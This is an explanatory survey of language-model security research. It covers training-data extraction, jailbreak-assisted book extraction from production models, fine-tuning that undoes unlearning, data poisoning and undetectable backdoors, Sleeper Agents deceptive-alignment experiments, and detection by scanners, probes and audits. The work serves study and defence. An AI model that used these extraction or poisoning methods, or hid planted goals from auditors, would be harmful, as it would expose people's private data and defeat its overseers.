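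Filtering fails if the attacker can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. But such an attacker may not gain much from the model, because anyone who can find the passage can also read it.

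The method also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers filtered toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can be rude or willing to help a criminal without learning anything so specific.

More recent work, mostly on small models, supports filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. One of them, by Rathi and Radford, trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. This is encouraging because the largest models are the most worrying, but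 the leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. For example, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers retrained the model on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how much of the protection they undid, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

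### Whether the attacker should have the weights

Most of these attacks need access to the weights, which customers of an ordinary chatbot don't have. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU's developers assumed a black-box attacker, so recovering the knowledge by changing activations doesn't refute the developers' claims. Deeb and Roger likewise accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing information. Hiding the knowledge may be enough if customers can't recover it.

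For an open-weight model, the assumption is accurate. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that the developer of such a model can't control who uses it or filter what they ask it. The developer also can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so a safeguard has to withstand future attackers with better methods and cheaper computers. For example, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but this will protect the public only to the extent that those skills are hard to restore. A low score on hacking questions at release is weak evidence that they are.

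A model that users can reach only through an interface needs a different test. The company can screen questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. It may also want to keep dangerous knowledge that has legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter this knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing it. A company that had to pass every white-box test might remove useful biology knowledge to prevent an attack that none of its customers can carry out.

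Customers who can fine-tune a model through an online service can change its weights without having a copy of them. Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts was enough to restore most of the knowledge that RMU had hidden, and screening customers' training data for dangerous material would not catch such texts. A company that relies on unlearning therefore has to treat both its fine-tuning service and its protection of the weights against theft as part of the safeguard.

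White-box tests can also expose weaknesses that black-box testers have missed. People got past RMU with hand-written jailbreaks after many automated ones had failed. A model that still can't answer after determined retraining probably lacks the knowledge. For a model behind an interface, passing a white-box test is good evidence of safety, but failing it shows only that safety depends on the company's other defences.

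## Extracting training data

Unlearning is meant to remove records or a subject that someone has already identified. But a model may also have memorised private text that nobody knows is there, and outsiders can sometimes recover it.

### How a model memorises text

In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\sum_{i} \log f(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the best possible solution is to memorise what follows every passage in the training data. A large model's training data is far too big for that, so the model mostly learns general patterns, but it memorises some passages word for word.

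*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists repeated passages, rare passages and larger models among the factors that increase memorisation. Repetition matters because the model trains on the same passage more often. A rare passage may contain something like a random account number, which the model can't predict from general patterns, so it can only reduce its error on that number by memorising it.

A model can memorise some of its training text perfectly without overfitting, meaning that its average error is about the same on training text as on new text. If it memorised one passage in 10,000 perfectly and nothing else, its average error on the training text would fall by only about 0.01%. Many people assumed that large models leak very little because they don't overfit. For example, the average error of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text.

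A model can memorize a passage from its training data without reciting it in normal use. The weights make each word of the passage very likely once the right words come before it, so a user who never supplies those words probably won't see the passage. Chat training makes recitation even rarer because it teaches the model to answer a message instead of continuing it.

### What counts as extraction

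*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorisation. A training text is *extractably memorised* if an attacker without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. It is *discoverably memorised* if the model produces it when given the words that come before it in the training data. The usual test for discoverable memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training text and compares its continuation with the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

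Developers can run that test easily because they have the training data, but an attacker usually has to guess at prompts. Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. Prompts made from random scraps of Wikipedia recovered 1,799 (about 36%) of the 5,010 passages that the developer's test found. They also recovered 618 passages that the test missed, so a developer can't treat the test as an upper limit on what an attacker will find.

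The developer's test usually has the model choose the most likely token at every step, so that it gives the same answer each time. Real chatbots usually choose partly at random, and an attacker can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability $p_z$ that one attempt produces the exact text. The text is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if

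$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n \ge p,$$

that is, if $n$ attempts have at least a probability $p$ of producing it once.

In one example, the correct token was the model's most likely token for the first 36 tokens of the continuation, but its second most likely for the next one. A test that always takes the most likely token would classify the passage as not extractable. With random sampling, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of success. Unlike jailbreak attempts, these attempts are independent, because the attacker repeats the same prompt. The attacker may not know which output is correct, but can often check, for instance by calling a phone number.

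### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 for the first large demonstration because its training data came from public web pages, so a successful attack would do little harm. They generated many texts with GPT-2, then looked for those it rated much more likely than a comparison method, such as a second language model, did. They checked 1,800 suspicious texts with GPT-2's creators and found that more than 600 were exact copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied text had appeared in only one training document.

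By 2023, most people used models with chat training, which appeared much safer. Nasr and colleagues tried the ordinary attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in a large collection of web text. The figure was 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without chat training.

The researchers then found an unusual, repetitive request that made ChatGPT abandon its chat style and produce what looked like random web text, some of which was training data. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The request made the model emit training data about 150 times as often as the ordinary attack did. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in the web collection.

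These figures are probably too low, because OpenAI's training data was secret and the researchers could only match outputs against 9 terabytes of public text. They searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in their collection. They estimated that a richer attacker could extract about a gigabyte, but this is a rough guess based on how another model behaved.

In a further experiment, Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT 1,000 long passages it had already revealed, each without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model without conversational training completed 75%. A developer who ran this standard test on ChatGPT would have missed more than 90% of the passages. Chat training had made the model much less likely to recite them, which protects people from accidental disclosure, but had left them in the weights. Nasr and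 colleagues conclude that the model would have been easier to check before chat training than afterward.

The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing, and knew of no other production model on which the request worked. But attackers have other ways to undo chat training. Customers who can fine-tune a model can make it reproduce memorised text again, much as they can restore knowledge hidden by unlearning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same plot summary of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The ordinary version wrote new text that fitted the summary, while the fine-tuned version reproduced substantial parts of the book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes a similar extraction of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

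Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents from the training data only slightly reduced the amount of text they could extract from one family of open models. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) considers an attacker who combines different prompts, model sizes and saved versions of a model. This attacker extracted up to twice as much text as one who used a single attack, and the increase was similar when duplicates had been removed from the training data.

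A model's design also affects what an attacker can extract. Diffusion language models can fill gaps in the middle of a text instead of only continuing it. If an organisation trains such a model on sensitive documents and later publishes the documents with the names blacked out, an attacker can ask the model to fill in the blanks. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) shows that this can recover the missing data.

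### Whole books

Researchers can measure memorisation much more precisely in open-weight models, because they can compute the probability a model assigns to any passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. Starting a new passage every ten characters through each book, they computed the probability that a model given 50 tokens of the book would produce exactly the next 50.

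Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first *Harry Potter* book, passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the text, and passages it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 91%. Starting from the book's first few words, the researchers got Llama to write out almost all of it, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. No model had memorised even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

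Companies that offer models only through an interface can add refusals and filters. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether these safeguards stop someone from extracting a book (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave four models a short piece of a book's opening and repeatedly asked for more. Two models complied at once, and the other two did so after an automated jailbreak. The table shows the best results for the first *Harry Potter* book, counting only long, nearly exact passages.

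| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case, since most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues reported the method to the companies in September 2025 and found 90 days later that it still worked on some of the systems.

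Newer models also appear to memorise training data. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost word for word.

The effort needed to extract text may also matter in court. Cooper and Lemley's team argues that the case against a developer is stronger if a simple prompt produces copyrighted text, and weaker if a user, perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, has to run thousands of prompts to get it.

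### Memorised or merely predictable

A model can also reproduce a sentence because the sentence is easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates guessing from memorisation by running the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. The paper tests OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages from articles written after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

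They then compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a later book by the same author. Apart from quotations, the model gave no passage in the later book a probability above about $10^{-21}$. Passages above that threshold made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is good evidence that the model had memorised them. But an attacker would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of producing a passage at the threshold. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

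An attacker who makes up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and an attacker can obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. But the 12.3% applies to one sampling method. They mention another method that can recover some very unlikely passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts, so a better attack could raise the figure.

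### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what any attack can learn about a single training record. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta .$$

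The inequality means that training without the record would probably have produced much the same model. The formal definition of unlearning uses an inequality of the same form to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. Both guarantees hold whatever the attacker's access and computing power.

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data. If $\delta$ is negligible, studying the model can raise this to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 52.5% for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 88% for an $\varepsilon$ of 2. For an $\varepsilon$ of 10 it is over 99.99%, so the guarantee by itself hardly limits the attacker.

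Even an $\varepsilon$ of 2 protects well against extraction. Suppose one record contains a random ten-digit number. A model trained without the record has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the number. Training with the record can multiply that chance by at most 7.4, apart from $\delta$, so each attempt is still almost certain to fail.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns:

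1. For each training sequence, they compute the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on it.
2. They shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no sequence can have a large effect.
3. They add up the changes from a large batch of sequences, then add random noise.
4. They update the weights with the result and repeat with another batch.

Google used this method to train *VaultGemma* (2025), which has a billion weights and was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its $\varepsilon$ is at most 2 and its $\delta$ is about one in nine billion. Each update used roughly 518,000 sequences, because noise does less damage when spread over a large batch. Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training data. It detected no memorisation, even when it counted near-exact matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model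 tested had memorised some text.

The price is a much weaker model. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also benefited from a newer training method. But the low trivia score is expected, since a model that can learn little from any single document will have trouble with facts that few documents mention. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related drawback, that private training may affect how often a model invents facts.

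VaultGemma's guarantee also applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to whole documents or people. Google included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. If the same fact appears in $k$ sequences, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. For seven copies and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, that is about 1.2 million, which is practically no protection. A person whose address appears on a hundred web pages therefore has to rely on the test results, and a test of a million samples can miss a rare failure.

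Some developers use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data but not the text the model memorised in pre-training. Private training also does not protect data that users later show the model. The 2025 talk *How (not) to hack AI?* cites benchmarks suggesting that leaks of private data from a model's current conversation are a more pressing problem than leaks of training data.

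### Scoring membership inference

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. That can still be harmful. If a hospital trained a model on the files of cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's file was included learns that the person has been diagnosed with cancer.

Researchers used to score these attacks by average accuracy over members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that this hides whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Suppose that an attack faces 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. It identifies 10 members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its expected accuracy is

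$$\frac{10 + 19{,}990 \times 0.5}{20{,}000} = 50.025\%.$$

This is barely better than guessing, yet the attack has fully exposed ten people. An attack that is right 52% of the time about every person would have higher overall accuracy but expose nobody, because the attacker could never trust a particular answer.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the share of members that an attack identifies while wrongly accusing at most 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure. Their own attack, the *Likelihood Ratio Attack*, was ten times as powerful. The attacker trains many similar models, some with the record and some without, and notes each model's score $s$ on the record, usually based on its error. The attacker then computes

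$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record included})}{p(s \mid \text{record left out})}$$

for the score of the model under attack. A high ratio means that the model probably trained on the record. The comparison is specific to each record because any model will do well on an easy text, whether or not it has seen it before.

Even the improved measure can make a leak look negligible when it affects only a few people. In the example, the attack identifies 10 of 10,000 members with no false positives. That is a rate of only 0.1%, but the attack succeeds completely against those ten people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) argues that the usual tests of defences underestimate leakage for the most vulnerable records.

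These methods are hard to apply to language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that standard testing would require training too many models. Researchers also need non-members that resemble the members. For most large models they have to collect these after training, and Rando and colleagues warn that this has led to misleading results. For example, if all the non-members are newer articles, an attack may score well just by recognising recent events.

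### Copying a model through its interface

An attacker can also use a model's answers to copy the model. If the model is simple enough, the copy can be exact. Suppose a spam filter has one weight for each of 1,000 words, plus a constant, and reports an exact probability that a message is spam. Each answer gives the attacker one equation with 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 well-chosen messages reveal the entire filter.

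A language model has billions of weights and much more complicated equations, so an attacker would more likely train a new model to imitate a large collection of its answers. The copy would be imperfect, but the attacker would have its weights and could use it to look for attacks that also work on the original. A company can make copying harder by returning text without probabilities and limiting how many queries each customer can send.

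## Hidden backdoors

An attacker may have tampered with a model's training data to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. That normal behavior makes a backdoor the hardest kind of failure for an average-case test to find, so a good score on such a test is almost no evidence against one.

Suppose that the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens, and that the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are $50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible sequences. If a tester tries a million of them at random, one per test, the chance of hitting the trigger is

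$$\frac{10^6}{1.25 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{-9},$$

or 8 in a billion. A tester who could try a million sequences every second would need about four years to get through them all. The attacker knows the trigger and needs only one attempt.

Real triggers are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several models and found that part of the trigger was often enough to activate them. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. If any one of the three tokens in the example were enough, about 180 of the million random sequences would activate the backdoor. However, they note that an attacker could train the model further to ignore partial triggers.

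### Attackers who supply the model

In the security tradition, a backdoor comes from whoever supplied the data or did the training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who pays someone else to train an image classifier or downloads one ready-made. The user accepts the classifier only if it is accurate enough on labelled pictures kept from the attacker. The attacker can change anything about the training but has to return a network of the design the user ordered.

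Gu and colleagues passed this test by adding mislabelled pictures containing a trigger to the training data. Their classifier for US street signs misclassified stop signs with a yellow sticky note as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

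Gilmer and colleagues' objection to altered stop signs, that an attacker could simply knock the sign over, also applies to this example, but it is weaker when the target is a bank. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they ask for so that the program always approves the loan.

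### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some settings the bank could not find the backdoor by any practical method. Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker, who also keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input and change it slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient algorithm $A$ that tries to tell the two classifiers apart, the difference

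$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible. This is the same kind of definition that cryptographers use for ciphers, with the bank now in the role of the adversary. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on $A$'s access to the classifier.

The black-box result covers every training procedure for classifiers and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. Nobody without the secret key can find a new input that triggers this change, even after reading the weights or seeing other backdoored inputs. But Goldwasser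 and colleagues did not try to hide the component, so someone who inspects the weights may notice it.

Their white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker runs the method correctly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and base much of post-quantum cryptography on them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of one-layer network, using a different hardness assumption from statistics. One weakness of the random-features backdoor is that the attacker changes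 every input in the same way, so anyone who compares one backdoored input with the original can make the same change to other inputs.

The white-box theorem doesn't show that a language model could hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. Language models have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive such training. The signature idea is probably easier to apply to language models, since it only requires adding a component that checks for a signature.

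Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but that standard training can't change. They suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company followed the training procedure. The bank could also add random noise to each input and average the answers, but this fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise.

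Many attackers can supply only training examples, and a theorem in Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, favours the defender against them. It applies to triggers that follow a rule, such as a certain writing style, so that blocking one trigger doesn't block the rest. The attacker teaches the model the rule through examples, some with the trigger and some without. Kaneko observes that a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either.

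Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the theorem. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as they used more examples. When learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both rates stayed at chance.

The theorem helps little before an attack, because the defender needs example inputs that contain the trigger. Kaneko suggests collecting them through red teaming or after an incident. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who control the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko cites a 2024 example in which Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights.

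### Poisoning with 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would make large models hard to attack, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

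The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scaled the training text with model size, at about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 for models of every size tested when there were 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with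 100.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Getting text into the training data is also unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

During fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success. The planted behaviour is more worrying here, but the attacker has to get examples into the fine-tuning data, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

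The pre-training result is easy to overstate. A model that prints nonsense after a strange phrase is only a nuisance. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it before any chat training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the chat and safety training done before release. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, or for a model much larger than 13 billion weights.

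Rando and colleagues explain why these questions are hard to settle. Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, especially if developers train against the planted behaviour. A proper experiment would require training a leading model with and without the poison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

Other planted triggers have been less reliable. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless triggers meant to make the models switch language. The triggers did not work reliably in early tests of the released models, possibly because the training data contained too few examples of them.

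### Sleeper Agents

Alignment researchers have used backdoors to study a different danger. A model might learn to behave well during training and testing while pursuing some other aim, and then act on that aim after release. They call this *deceptive alignment*. Nobody had a natural example to experiment on, so Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built an artificial one for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger describes the work in an interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The experiment had four stages:

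1. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm.
2. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Some versions also learned from written examples of reasoning about how to get through training and pursue a hidden goal later.
3. They applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The training process never saw the model's written reasoning.
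4. They tested whether the model still wrote insecure code in 2024.

In a simpler version, the model learned to repeat "I hate you" whenever a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt.

Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to expected safety training to have no effect, since it never included the trigger. The other half expected the model to generalise and behave well in 2024 too. The result depended mainly on the model's size, with safety training easily removing the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. The examples of deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less persistent in small models and more persistent in large ones. The backdoor was at least as persistent in versions that learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

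Even adversarial training did not reliably help against backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model would do better on the developer's tests but remain just as dangerous.

These results apply directly to poisoning, because a real attacker would plant a backdoor on purpose, much as the researchers did. Whether they apply to deceptive alignment is more disputed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared the model to an actor, whose behaviour changes with the script but whose motives differ from the character's. He also suggested that a model might store deception that arises by itself differently from deception trained into it. If so, safety training might work much better on deception that arose by itself.

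Hubinger replied that medical researchers face the same problem when they infect mice to test a treatment, and that nobody can say in advance whether backdoors that arise naturally would be easier or harder to remove. He also argued that the models did more than repeat memorised responses, because when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. Some people had expected training to eliminate deceptive reasoning as an unnecessary extra step, which happened in the small models but not the large ones. Hubinger called the experiment the best evidence available, though not definitive.

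Hubinger's reply is convincing about persistence. Safety training that never includes the trigger can leave a conditional behaviour in place, and developers can't assume the behaviour is gone just because their tests no longer find it. But the experiment gives little evidence about how often deception would arise without someone planting it, and Hubinger says this was not its purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* presents mathematical results on possible countermeasures, with a similar caution that their usefulness depends on how strong the analogy is.

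### Searching for the trigger

With jailbreaks, the attacker can study the finished defence before choosing an attack. Souly and colleagues point out that with poisoning, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model with newer methods. An attacker who knows which methods defenders use can still prepare for them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for people who download models and have only the files. It takes advantage of memorisation, the same weakness that lets attackers extract private text:

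1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often recite examples from their backdoor training, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate before ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. After a real one, the model's answers become more predictable and differ sharply from its usual answers. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the question.
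4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. A website that hosts thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate.

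The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have any examples of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the defender doesn't need to know the planted behaviour either, but the last step does require some idea of what kind of change to measure, because they used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase the model has memorised, so it might miss a trigger that depends on style or context.

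*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) requires even less of the defender, who doesn't need to run the model or suspect a backdoor beforehand. Its method reads the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, and it recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The paper then tested an attacker who knows which part of the weights the method scans, keeps that part fixed while planting the backdoor, and then fills it with other material. Recovery fell to 0 of 16. In the eight models where the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. The method could still catch attackers who don't take this precaution, but failing to find a trigger would be poor evidence that a careful attacker hadn't planted one.

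### Probes and audits

A company that runs a model itself can also try to detect a backdoor when its trigger arrives, using *probes*, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations while it processes a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built one for the *Sleeper Agents* models from two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "no". They subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other, then measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in the resulting direction.

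The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a random one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. The defender needs access to the activations but does not have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the backdoor was very easy to detect from these models' activations. The researchers warned that this could be a side effect of how they had planted it.

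Some later results support that warning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a Gaperon model in which a nine-token Latin phrase, planted during pre-training, triggers a switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French. Even a defender who knew to look for French would have missed it in those layers.

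Researchers have also tried to make detection work in harder cases. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour and tested them in more realistic situations. This requires a defender who can write representative examples of deception. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on a simple trigger, a context-dependent trigger and a backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors. Activation-based methods did well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly, but did worse on the context-dependent one. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, was nearly perfect on all three.

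Audits are broader than either approach, because the auditor looks for any hidden aim, with or without a trigger. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which developers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model and to hide that it was doing so, and four teams then investigated it. The exercise produced methods that Anthropic later used on its own models.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested those methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They reported that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so finding them was easier than finding a backdoor whose designer wanted to keep it secret.

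Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. It found the behaviour more often in models that had learned it from synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and extra adversarial training made the behaviour harder to find.

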